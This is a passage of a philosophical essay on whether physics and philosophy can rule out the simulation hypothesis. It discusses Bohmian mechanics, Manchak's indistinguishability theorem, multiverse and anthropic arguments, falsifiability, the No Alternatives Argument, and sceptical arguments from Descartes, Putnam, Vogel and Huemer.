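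In *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025), Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet argue that the experiment does not challenge Bohmian mechanics. The team had calculated its speeds from the amount of light in each waveguide, which is given by |ψ|². Bohmian mechanics predicts the same |ψ|² as standard quantum mechanics, so it predicts the same fractions of light and the same "speeds". *Tunneling photons pose no challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (2025) comes to the same conclusion. Drezet and colleagues also estimate that the leakage of light through the mirrors gives the Bohmian photons a velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, which is compatible with the phase measurement.

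Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* that the clock gives such a high speed because it doesn't measure time inside the step. A wave confined to the first waveguide is the sum of a symmetric wave, which has the same sign in both waveguides, and an antisymmetric one, which has opposite signs. At the edge of the step, the two cancel in the second waveguide. The antisymmetric wave dies away faster, so further in they no longer cancel and light appears there. The fraction of light in the second waveguide therefore reflects how quickly the two waves fade with depth and doesn't measure how long a photon has been travelling. They reach this conclusion from both standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory.

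In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025) accept that Bohmian mechanics predicts the light they recorded and dispute only that the guidance equation describes how the photons move. The fraction initially grows according to the same formula above and below the step's energy, and they see no reason why it should measure speed in one case but not the other. They also construct an alternative theory in which photons enter the step at the measured speed and turn back at random depths. Equal numbers move in each direction, so there is no overall flow, and the density is the same as in Bohm's theory.

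This alternative shows that the experiment does not refute the guidance equation. Both theories predict the same camera image, so the image cannot favour either. The experiment doesn't favour standard quantum mechanics on the photons' speed either, because that theory assigns them no paths along which they could have a speed. *Critical reexamination of a recent challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (Di Matteo, 2025) fits the data with both Bohm's theory and Edward Nelson's stochastic mechanics, in which particles move partly at random.

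The dispute did reveal another case of underdetermination. Klaers and colleagues note that one can add to the flow of particles any flow that circulates without piling up anywhere, which changes the paths without changing the density. Infinitely many guidance equations therefore give the same density, just as infinitely many velocities are possible for Newton's universe, and Bohmians have to choose their equation on grounds such as simplicity.

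### How physicists choose

The main attraction of Bohmian mechanics is its account of measurement. In standard quantum mechanics, the wave function follows Schrödinger's equation until a measurement, when it collapses to a single result, but the theory has no exact definition of measurement. In Bohmian mechanics, a measurement is an ordinary physical process, and it has one result because the particles in the measuring device's pointer are in one place.

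Bohmian mechanics requires an additional equation and an influence that acts instantly over any distance. Bell proved that, barring some exotic assumptions, any theory in which measurements have single results must give up locality in some way to match quantum predictions. In Bohm's theory, however, the influence is explicit, and it seems to require a universal "now" that special relativity does not include. *Relativistic Bohmian trajectories of photons via weak measurements* describes this apparent conflict as "a formidable challenge" for Bohmians.

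Supporters of Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation object to Bohm's theory for a different reason. Everett kept only the wave function and Schrödinger's equation. In his theory, a measurement divides the wave function into branches, one for each result, and all the results occur. Bohm's wave function has the same branches, so Everettians say that his particles merely pick out one of many worlds the theory already contains. They propose removing the particles, much as absolute velocity can be removed from Newton's theory. But Bohmians can reply that instrument pointers and people consist of particles, so without particles there would be no results.

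The historian and philosopher of physics James Cushing argued in 1994 that standard quantum mechanics prevailed over Bohmian mechanics by historical accident. De Broglie presented his version at a conference in 1927 but soon gave it up after criticism. In 1932, John von Neumann published a proof that physicists took to rule out any such theory, and few noticed its flaw until Bell explained it in the 1960s. By the time Bohm published, a generation of physicists had learned the Copenhagen interpretation, the view associated with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Cushing thought that if events had happened in a different order, physicists might have adopted the pilot wave theory first and regarded Copenhagen as the eccentric alternative.

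In 2025, Nature emailed a survey on these questions to more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% views in which the theory describes only our knowledge, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% theories in which the wave function collapses spontaneously. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct rather than just adequate or useful. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in the double-slit experiment, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless.

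MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll of 33 participants at a 2011 conference in Austria. None of them preferred Bohmian mechanics, according to Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*. In *Why Bohmian Mechanics?*, Gisin (2018) observes that the theory appeals more to philosophers than to physicists, and he blames Bohmians for this.

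These figures are weak evidence about which theory is true. If Cushing is right, they partly reflect what people learned as students. In Nature's survey, only 20% of those who had researched the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen.

### The colour of the sky

The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2022) argues in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence* that the evidence does not support Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics equally, because Bohmian mechanics has reproduced only a small part of what quantum theory predicts. The proof that the two theories make the same predictions covers a fixed number of slow-moving particles. Most of the evidence for quantum theory also involves light or the creation of particles, for which physicists use quantum field theory.

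Wallace's simplest example is the color of the sky, which is blue because air molecules scatter blue light several times more strongly than red. Physicists can explain this roughly without quantum theory, but they need a quantum theory of light to calculate exactly how blue the sky is. Bohm's theory of particles does not include light, so it cannot be used for this calculation.

The problem extends to experiments that seem to involve only slow particles. Bohmians recover measurement results from the positions of things such as pointers, so they have to describe the apparatus as well as the particle. In the two-slit experiment, an electron typically hits a phosphor screen, which gives off a flash of light, so the standard Bohmian account stops just before the result appears. Wallace examines eight experiments that the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses to introduce quantum mechanics and finds that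 none, as Maudlin describes them, falls wholly within the theory's range. The original Stern–Gerlach experiment probably does, because it deposited silver atoms on a plate until there were enough to see.

Bohmian mechanics is hard to extend to quantum field theory. In Bohmian mechanics, particle positions appear in the exact basic laws and also make up the positions of visible objects. Nothing in quantum field theory obviously does both, because particles are only an approximate description that depends on the energies involved. Physicists describe matter as quarks and gluons at high energies, and as protons and neutrons at lower ones. Even an electron's charge and mass vary with the energy at which it interacts, so it is unclear which values belong in a guidance equation.

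Bohmians reply that they already have models of this kind. Tumulka (2018), in *On Bohmian Mechanics, Particle Creation, and Relativistic Space-Time*, describes extensions of the theory in which particles can appear and disappear, and other Bohmians have proposed models with definite fields instead of particles. The physicist Jean Bricmont says that such models yield all the predictions of the usual field theories. Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici add that the infinities in quantum field theory are signs of unsolved physical problems, and that it is therefore unfair to fault Bohmians for not reproducing that theory. Wallace answers that physicists have understood these infinities since the 1970s. He challenges anyone who thinks the models succeed to calculate, for example, how often electrons and positrons scatter off each other, including the first quantum corrections, and to follow the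 calculation through to the visible record.

The test may require more than Bohmians need to show. If they found a quantity that fixes the positions of pointers, and a law that keeps it in the standard distribution, their theory would agree with standard quantum mechanics in every experiment, as it does for slow particles. But Wallace says nobody has done this for a realistic theory of interacting fields, and Bricmont's assurance doesn't provide the quantity or the law. Even the defence of Bohm's theory against the Dutch experiment relied on treating photons as slow particles with mass, and Drezet and colleagues acknowledge that the Bohmian treatment of photons has open questions. So the equivalence that Goldstein describes has been proved only for part of physics, though Bohmians hope it extends to the rest.

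Wallace points out that even if Everett's interpretation were incoherent, this would not enable Bohmians to predict the magnetism of the electron. His point is an objection to defending underdetermination on the grounds that Everett's incoherence leaves Bohm's theory with no better rival.

### Agreement by proof and agreement by definition

Bohm's theory could have failed even for slow particles. If its guidance equation had given particles twice the velocity, they would have spread to four times their original width while the wave only doubled in width, and experiments would have refuted the theory. Bohmians had to prove that their equation avoids such errors, and they still have to do so for light.

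A perfect simulation matches physics by definition, so its defenders don't have to prove that the predictions agree, as defenders of Bohmian mechanics do with standard quantum mechanics. If physicists replaced quantum field theory, defenders of the simulation hypothesis could say that the computer had always been simulating the new theory.

Bohmians who simply assume the standard starting distribution also stipulate part of their agreement with standard quantum mechanics, so the contrast with the simulation hypothesis is not complete. But they derive the results of a great many experiments from that one distribution and two equations, while the simulation hypothesis adopts all the results along with the physics that predicts them.

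A perfect simulation matches ordinary physics by definition, so its agreement is more secure than that between Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics. Laudan and Leplin's warning that an equivalence may not last applies to Bohmian mechanics, which could lose its agreement if Valentini's exceptions were found or if no version for fields worked. Neither discovery would distinguish a perfect simulation from an unsimulated world with the same physics. But because this agreement holds by definition, it is not an achievement of the simulation hypothesis. To be in the Bohmians' position, the hypothesis's defenders would have to specify a computer and a program and derive the observed physics from them, and the derivation might give the wrong physics.

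## Regions and universes that no one can observe

We can see only part of the universe, because the Big Bang happened a finite time ago and light travels at a finite speed. Distance prevents us from checking claims about the rest, whereas nobody can check the path that Bohmian mechanics assigns to an electron even though the electron is in the laboratory. Some physicists think that claims about the unseen parts of the universe are unscientific unless someone can test them. Others judge such claims by how well they fit with theories that explain what we do see.

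### What observers cannot learn about spacetime

General relativity constrains how spacetime curves around each point but allows it many overall shapes. An observer trying to determine the actual shape has only the signals that have arrived so far. These come from the observer's past light cone, the set of events from which something travelling no faster than light could have reached the observer.

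In 1977 the philosopher David Malament conjectured that these signals almost never determine the overall structure of spacetime, and J. B. Manchak proved it in 2009. Linford (2026) explains the theorem in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*. A spacetime M is observationally indistinguishable from a spacetime M′ if, for every point in M, some point in M′ has a past with exactly the same geometry. Manchak proved that almost every spacetime is indistinguishable in this sense from another with a different overall structure. The second spacetime also obeys every local law that holds in the first, where a local law is one about the immediate surroundings of each point, such as Einstein's equations.

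Manchak built the second spacetime from an endless line of copies of the first, M. He started with a list of light cones that together cover M, so that every observer's past lies inside at least one of them. He gave each light cone on the list its own copy of M and left the cone intact there. Elsewhere in the copy he cut a slit and joined its edges to a slit in a connecting copy, which leads in turn to the next copy in the line. Anyone who passes through a slit enters another copy. The resulting spacetime contains every past found in M but differs from M, so nobody in M can rule out living in the second spacetime.

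The only exceptions are spacetimes with a point whose past is the entire spacetime. According to *Determinism and general relativity* (2020), these all contain paths on which a traveller could return to their own past. In every other case better telescopes would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the geometry of their past light cone perfectly, as *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) points out.

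In 2011 Manchak strengthened the result by removing a single point from one of the connecting copies, so that the new spacetime lacks four properties the original may have had. One is global hyperbolicity, which roughly means that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws, determines everything else. Linford uses a related theorem to argue that we cannot find out whether all of physical reality had a beginning. A beginning requires a consistent ordering of earlier and later throughout spacetime, and every spacetime is indistinguishable from one without such an ordering.

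Most people would dismiss the clothesline as contrived, since scientists normally assume that unseen regions resemble the ones they observe. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) considers whether such spacetimes could be excluded by the cosmological principle, which says that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. But it also endorses Norton's sceptical conclusion that we are at a loss to justify our preference for reasonable spacetimes over contrived ones.

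Manchak's indistinguishability can hold in only one direction. Someone on the clothesline might have a slit in their past and receive signals that nobody in M receives. The simulation hypothesis has a similar asymmetry. If our world is unsimulated, every observer in it would have a counterpart with the same experiences in a perfect simulation, provided simulated beings are conscious. But if our world is simulated, someone in base reality can look at the computer that runs it, which nobody can do if our world is unsimulated.

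### How inflation leads to other universes

The multiverse is a collection of regions with very different conditions from ours. Unlike Manchak's clothesline, which nobody thinks a physical process produced, it comes from a theory about the origin of the universe we see.

According to the theory of inflation, the very early universe expanded extremely fast, driven by a state called a false vacuum, whose gravity is repulsive. Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* reviews the evidence. The cosmic background radiation, light left over from the hot early universe, has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000. Without inflation, regions would have had to exchange signals at a hundred times the speed of light to reach the same temperature in time. Inflation explains the uniformity because the regions reached the same temperature while they were tiny and close together,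 before the expansion stretched them apart. The simplest inflationary models also predict the observed pattern of slight variations in the radiation.

A false vacuum decays like a radioactive substance. Where it decays, inflation stops and an ordinary universe begins, but the rest keeps expanding. Guth gives a simplified example in which space triples in size in each interval while a third of the false vacuum decays. The amount of false vacuum therefore doubles in each interval and is 1,024 times the original after ten. Each interval also produces new "pocket universes". Guth thinks inflation is almost always eternal in this way. We generally cannot see the other pockets because the space between them and us expands too fast for light to cross.

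Other pockets may differ from ours. String theory, an attempt to unify gravity with the other forces, seems to allow an enormous number of vacuum states, perhaps 10^1000, each with its own apparent laws and constants. Eternal inflation could produce pockets in every one of these states.

### Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant

Physicists have used the multiverse mainly to explain the cosmological constant, which corresponds to the energy density of empty space and accelerates the expansion of the universe. Vilenkin writes in *Anthropic predictions* that a straightforward estimate from quantum theory gives about 10^94 grams per cubic centimetre. The observed value is about 7 × 10^−30, more than 120 powers of ten smaller. In 1987, when astronomers knew only that the constant was tiny or zero, the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large it could be in a universe that contains observers.

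Weinberg assumed that observers need galaxies. As a universe expands, its matter thins out, but the density of vacuum energy stays the same and eventually dominates. Its repulsion then stops matter from gathering into new galaxies, so galaxies have to form before that happens. The most distant ones known in 1987 had a redshift z of about 4.5, which means that the universe has expanded by a factor of 1 + z = 5.5 since their light set out. Matter was then 5.5³, or about 170, times as dense as it is now. A more careful treatment of how matter collapses raises the limit by a factor of π²/3, or about 3.3. *Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015) gives the result as

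ρᵥ < (π²/3)(1 + z)³ρₘ ≈ 550ρₘ

Here ρᵥ is the density of vacuum energy and ρₘ is the present density of matter. Astronomers have since found galaxies at redshifts of about 10, which raises the limit to about 4,000 ρₘ.

Vilenkin stresses that such a bound is not a prediction, because no observer could find it violated. A prediction must specify how likely a typical observer is to see each value. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1997) calculated these probabilities in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, assuming that all values in the relevant range are equally common among universes and that the number of observers depends on how much matter ends up in galaxies. A year later, two teams of astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implied a vacuum density of about 2.3 times the density of matter.

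Weinberg recalls in *Living in the Multiverse* that the 1997 calculation gave a value this small a probability of 12%. Better data later raised this to 15.6%, with a median value of 13.3 times the density of matter. The probability falls to 7.2% under a different assumption about how large a clump of matter must be to keep the heavy elements that planets need. Weinberg also recalls that a journal editor objected to publishing anthropic calculations, which reason from the existence of observers. The three physicists tried to persuade the editor by pointing out that their paper gave a strong reason to abandon the anthropic explanation if the constant turned out to be too small.

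More recent work suggests that our cosmological constant is smaller than anthropic reasoning predicts. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) modelled universes with constants from zero to 100,000 times ours. The share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaks at about 27% for constants between a hundredth of ours and ours, and it falls below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times ours. If the number of observers is proportional to this share, the median observer measures a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5% measure one as small as ours. In Weinberg's later calculation, the median was only about six times ours. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or other constants must also vary between universes.

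Replacing 15.6% with 0.5% makes the observed constant about thirty times weaker as evidence for this kind of multiverse. A calculation about stars can therefore lower the probability that unobservable universes exist.

### Whether a scientific theory has to be testable

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) argue, following Popper, that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. They think the multiverse fails this requirement because its supporters could explain the cosmological constant in the same way whatever its value. Some versions of the multiverse can be tested, but refuting one would not refute the others. Ellis and Silk also point out that elegant ideas, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, have often misled physicists. They worry that if the multiverse is exempted from testing, pseudoscientists will ask for the same exemption.

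In *Beyond Falsifiability*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2018) defends the multiverse as ordinary science. He ranks theories by how far anyone could test them. Theories that no conceivable observation could contradict rank lowest, and Popper thought Adler's psychology was one of these. The second level contains theories with tests that we can imagine but never carry out. The third contains theories whose tests are possible but impractical, for example because they need a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy. The fourth contains theories that experiments can test for only some values of their parameters, and the highest contains theories that a feasible experiment could refute outright.

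Carroll draws the important boundary between the bottom group, whose theories make no definite claim about the world, and all the others, which might be true. The multiverse in general belongs with theories whose tests we can imagine but never carry out, since we can imagine looking beyond our horizon. Versions in which pocket universes form often enough to collide rank higher, because another one would have hit ours and left circular marks in the background radiation. Cosmologists have searched for such marks and used the results to limit how often pockets can form. Carroll thinks it would be strange if the multiverse were scientific at one rate of formation and unscientific at another.

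Carroll also argues that scientists never judge theories by falsifiability alone. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. Both theories fit all the evidence so far and are equally falsifiable, but every sensible physicist would think the rival far less probable, because it adds a complication that explains nothing. Carroll wants physicists to assess the multiverse in the same way, by its prior probability and by how well it explains what we observe. He admits that this may never settle whether the multiverse exists. It is unclear how to calculate what proportion of universes in an infinite multiverse have a given property, and Carroll can imagine our confidence in the multiverse still being between 0.2 and 0.8 a century from now.

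Ellis and Silk are right that a multiverse in which every value occurs somewhere is compatible with any observation. But the calculations of Weinberg and of Sorini and colleagues assign probabilities to what we should observe, so our observations can fit the multiverse hypothesis well or badly. The stronger objection is that these probabilities depend heavily on what physicists use as a stand-in for observers, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

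### Untestable consequences of testable theories

*Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) describes the multiverse as a prediction of theories that scientists could in principle falsify, and supporters of the multiverse often say that it is not a theory in its own right. Someone who thinks that inflation is 80% probable, and that it entails other pocket universes, should think those universes are at least 80% probable.

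Inflation itself produces the other pocket universes, whereas a programmer would be an optional addition to general relativity. The same expansion explains the even background radiation and outpaces the decay of the false vacuum, so a physicist would have to change the theory to keep one effect without the other. The argument is weaker for universes with different constants, which Weinberg's explanation requires. As Ellis and Silk point out, that explanation relies on string theory, which no experiment has confirmed.

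### Evidence from the failure to find a rival

Many physicists trust string theory partly because nobody has found another way to unify the forces. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) try to prove that failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory. Scientists are more likely to fail if the theory has few possible rivals, and a theory with fewer possible rivals is more likely to be right.

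The proof concerns a theory H and the number of its alternatives, which must fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. It rests on five assumptions:

- If we already knew the number of alternatives, learning that scientists had found none would tell us nothing more about H.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes a fruitless search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
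- A larger number of alternatives never makes H more likely to be correct.
- We are unsure how many alternatives there are, and for at least two of the numbers we consider possible, the larger makes both a fruitless search and the correctness of H less likely.

A fruitless search therefore raises the probability of H, unless we are certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

For example, suppose that H is equally likely to have few rivals or many. If there are few, H has a 50% chance of being correct and scientists have a 60% chance of finding no rival. If there are many, H has a 10% chance of being correct and scientists have a 20% chance of finding no rival. The initial probability of H is therefore 30%. If scientists search and find no rival, the probability that there are few rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the probability of H to 40%.

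Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be too hard for present science. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is too hard, in which case scientists would fail to find a rival 90% of the time, however many there were. If it is not too hard, they would fail 50% of the time if there are few rivals and 10% of the time if there are many. A fruitless search now raises the probability of H only from 30% to 33%, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 50% to 75%. The theorem guarantees some support for H, but it may be negligible.

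Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof assumes what it is meant to establish. An empiricist who thinks only observations can support a theory has no reason to accept that the number of rivals matters, since scientists do not pick theories at random.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out one of the five makes the background claim less probable. Van Basshuysen concludes that the other four should each fall from 10% to about 9.9%, even though there are fewer alternatives. But the calculation seems to count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through its effect on the background claim. If we count it once, each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises to about 11%. The example still illustrates that the quality of the rivals matters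 as well as their number.

Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument gives a theory significant support only if we choose implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful field of research.

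That reply depends on the field's record. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) concedes that the argument is not significant by itself. It becomes stronger if earlier theories without known rivals later passed tests, or if the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. But *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects to using general relativity as a precedent, because Einstein checked his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them, and rival theories existed at the time.

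Even a strong no alternatives argument could not favour an unsimulated world over a perfect simulation. Dawid and colleagues treat theories with identical predictions, such as Bohmian mechanics and the Copenhagen version of quantum mechanics, as one theory. A fruitless search for alternatives supports the claim that future observations will agree with our physics, but they would agree equally well inside a perfect simulation. Arguing that nobody has found a better explanation of the world than a simulator would also achieve little. Dawid and colleagues note that philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing that could show how strong such an argument is.

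### Simulators and the charge of pseudoscience

No tested theory implies that there is a simulator. Inflation includes a process that would produce other universes, but physics describes no process that would produce a programmer outside ours. Computers can simulate many physical systems, but it doesn't follow that anyone is simulating us. Bostrom tries to connect the two with premises about technology and the number of simulated people.

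Carroll thinks scientists have to take a hypothesis seriously if it might be true and its truth would affect how we understand what we observe. The multiverse meets both conditions. For instance, if the cosmological constant varies from place to place, physicists have much less reason to look for a formula that fixes its value. The hypothesis that we live in a perfect simulation might be true, and it is not in Carroll's bottom group, because someone in base reality could check it. But it fails the second, since physicists who believed it would go on looking for the same laws.

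The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2021) calls the simulation hypothesis pseudoscience, mainly because its supporters do not explain how the simulation works. She compares it to the story of Jesus healing the blind, which she considers religious because it leaves out how the healing happened, not because such healing is impossible. Supporters of the hypothesis assume that some algorithm can reproduce general relativity and the standard model of particle physics as precisely as experiments have confirmed them, but nobody knows of one.

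Hossenfelder thinks a partial simulation makes matters worse. The program would have to recognise conscious beings and fill in whatever they were about to look at without contradicting itself. Climate scientists face a similar problem because their models cannot directly compute processes smaller than about 10 kilometres. They have to approximate these processes and check the results against real weather, but a simulator might have nothing to check against.

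In a Literary Hub excerpt from her book *Existential Physics* (2022), Hossenfelder says the hypothesis annoys her because it "intrudes on the terrain of physicists". In an earlier post, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, she complains that "the programmer did it" explains nothing.

Hossenfelder accepts that the hypothesis could still be true. Her objection is most effective against people who claim that simulations of worlds like ours would be easy to run and therefore numerous, because those people need to explain how to run them. The bare claim that we live in a perfect simulation requires only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that we know what it is. A blog post, *The right reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis* (2021), adds that her objections do not apply to a very limited simulation, such as one built to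 observe the reactions of a few prisoners. According to the post, we should still doubt that we are in a simulation because an ordinary world is a simpler assumption, but there is no need to call the idea pseudoscience.

"Pseudoscience" usually means something people wrongly present as science. The term would fairly describe the claim that physics has shown we probably live in a simulation. Philosophers who say only that physics leaves the possibility open are making a metaphysical claim, so the label does not fit it.

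## The deceiving demon and the brain in a vat

A physicist can change their mind about absolute velocity or distant universes and keep the rest of science, but René Descartes' demon hypothesis is an alternative to all of science at once. In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes supposed that a powerful and cunning being was giving him all his sensory experiences, so that he would seem to see rocks and trees even if there were none. He was looking for a belief that would survive this doubt, and he found one in his own existence, since the demon could not deceive him if he did not exist.

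Before the demon, Descartes considered that he might be dreaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* notes that dreams may be too faint and incoherent to pass for waking life, and that the demon's powers are unexplained. Perhaps for these reasons, philosophers now usually imagine a brain in a vat, which a supercomputer stimulates exactly as ordinary surroundings would stimulate a brain in a body.

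The sceptic argues that if you know it is sunny, you know that you are not a brain in a vat with a false experience of sunshine. But you don't know that you are not such a brain, the sceptic says, so you don't know that it is sunny.

Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, shows that the second premise needs more support than the claim that your experience would be the same in the vat. He imagines that his laptop vanished while he was looking out of the window, and that the evening light on his glass table now happens to give him exactly the experience of a laptop. His experience would be the same if the laptop were there, yet he can reject the story because he knows how unlikely it is. A sceptic therefore needs a scenario in which his background beliefs about what is likely are false too.

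The simulation hypothesis may not imply that most of our beliefs are false. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation has mostly true beliefs about their world. If so, living in a simulation would not make us wrong about the weather, but we could still ask whether there is any reason to reject the claim that a computer simulates our world.

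### Kukla's recipe for rivals

In 1996 the philosopher André Kukla gave a method for turning any theory T into rivals that predict the same observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three such rivals. In the first, everything observable is as T implies, but T is false. In the second, the world obeys T while someone is observing it and some incompatible theory the rest of the time. In the third, powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T appear true.

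The recipe gives three worlds when applied to the germ theory of disease. In the first, patients fall ill as if there were bacteria, but there are none. In the second, which resembles a partial simulation, bacteria exist only while someone is looking through a microscope. In the third, deceivers supply our experiences of both patients and microscopes.

Kyle Stanford replies that the recipe only reproduces Descartes' deceiver. The possibility of such a deceiver casts as much doubt on your belief that there is a chair in the room as on a biologist's belief in bacteria, so it reveals no special weakness in science. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, he complains that such recipes exchange the problem of underdetermination for "familiar philosophical chestnuts".

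This is a good reason why biologists need not rule out a demon before they publish, but it doesn't show that there is no demon. Whether we live in a simulation is one of the old general questions that Stanford sets aside, so anyone who asks it needs some other way to answer it.

### Putnam's argument about meaning

In 1981 Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not truly say that it was a brain in a vat. His argument depends on how words refer to things. If an ant happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand, few people would say that the ant has depicted him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle behind this judgment, which is that a word can refer to a thing only if the two are causally connected in the right way.

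Putnam had already supported this view with a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even so, Putnam thought, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids speakers on each planet had dealt with.

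Thorpe applies the principle to a scenario in which you have always been a brain in a vat and nothing exists apart from your brain and its vat. The argument then goes like this:

1. If you are in this scenario, you have never seen or touched a brain, or talked to anyone who has.
2. You therefore lack the causal contact with brains that you would need in order to think about them.
3. So if you are in this scenario, you cannot even entertain the thought that you are.
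4. But you can entertain that thought.
5. So you are not in this scenario.

A sceptic may object to the fourth step, which assumes that you can think about brains. If thinking about brains requires contact with them, you seem entitled to that assumption only if you already know that you are not in the vat. A lifelong brain in a vat could also recite the argument. Putnam's defenders can reply that the conclusion would be true in that brain's language, where "brain" refers at most to something in the computer's program, which the speaker is not. But if the argument succeeds for every speaker, it is hard to see how it could reassure any of them about their surroundings.

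Even if the argument works, it does not cover a brain recently put in a vat. If surgeons moved your brain to a vat last night, you had already learned the word "brain" from people who had brains, so you can truly say that you are a brain in a vat. Clark Glymour made this point in 1982, and many others have repeated it.

Thorpe replies that switching to the recent case does not help the sceptic. If you lived normally until last night, most of what you learned is still good evidence, including your belief that nobody has the technology to keep a brain in a vat. You can use that belief to reject the scenario, as Thorpe used his knowledge of light to reject the story about the laptop. He concludes that any scenario either leaves you enough evidence to reject it or is so radical that Putnam's argument applies.

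Some cases seem to fall in between, however. Suppose the surgeons also replaced your memories. You learned the word "brain" in the ordinary way, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply, but the surgeons may have planted your beliefs about technology.

Putnam's argument does not clearly apply to the simulation hypothesis, even though the hypothesis concerns people who have always been simulated. If we are simulated, we learned the word "computer" from simulated machines, none of which is running our world. But unlike in Thorpe's scenario, there would be designers who know what a computer is. If they modelled our machines on theirs, our word may be connected to theirs, just as you can learn a word from someone who has seen a thing that you have not. "Computer" also seems to apply to anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of, while "water" applies only to a particular substance. We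 can even avoid the word and say that something outside our space is carrying out a series of steps that produces everything we observe. Putnam's argument gives no reason to think that this is false.

### Ordinary objects as the best explanation

Another answer to the sceptic, which philosophers trace back to John Locke, is that a world of ordinary objects explains our experience better than a deceiver does. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, developed this answer using facts about space. Two solid objects cannot be in the same place at once, and someone who believes in real objects needs no special rule to explain this. A computer stores only numbers that stand for positions and could store the same position for two objects, so its programmers need an extra rule to prevent this. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, similarly argues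 that a world of objects in space explains more systematically why our visual experience is spatial.

*Skepticism and elegance* (2013), by Matthew Gifford, objects that having a shape is different from appearing to have it. A believer in real objects must also explain why square things look square, and Gifford thinks this defeats the argument.

Vogel's argument has a further problem when used against a perfect simulation. Physicists already have a special rule, that no two electrons can share the same state, which helps keep solid things apart. The rule doesn't apply to photons, any number of which can share a state. A computer that simulated all of physics would include this rule, so it would need no rules beyond those physicists already need.

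Reynolds argues in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses* that the sceptic misleads us into treating belief in a table as an inference to the best explanation, when seeing the table is enough to justify the belief. This may be right about tables, but nobody can see whether a computer is producing the table, so the argument gives no reason to reject the simulation hypothesis.

### The price of copying our experience

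Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, objects that a deceiver could produce any experience at all. He compares the deceiver hypothesis to the theory that God pushes the planets along the paths Kepler described. God could equally well have pushed them along any other paths, or switched them from Kepler's paths to others on some New Year's Day. The God theory therefore makes the observed motions very improbable, whereas Newton's law of gravitation leads us to expect them.

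To show how improbable our experience would be, Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and they all looked like static. He argues that almost every possible sequence of experiences would be just as meaningless. If a brain in a vat could have any of them, and we had no reason to expect one more than another, it would almost certainly not see tables and trees.

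The sceptic can respond by defining the deceiver as one who produces exactly our experience, but this doesn't help. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible patterns of experience, and that before considering our own we give a deceiver a probability of 10%. If the deceiver is equally likely to choose any pattern, the probability that there is a deceiver who produces ours is 10% × 1/1,000 = 0.01%. Redefining the deceiver raises the likelihood of our experience from 1/1,000 to 1, but it lowers the prior probability from 10% to 0.01%, so the product is the same.

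A deceiver defined to copy our pattern is certain to produce it, so the likelihood is 1. But deceivers who choose that pattern had only a thousandth of the original 10%, so their prior probability is 0.01%, and its product with the likelihood is again 0.01%. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a reply to readers of his book of the same name, Huemer says the extra assumption lowers the prior probability by at least as much as it raises the likelihood.

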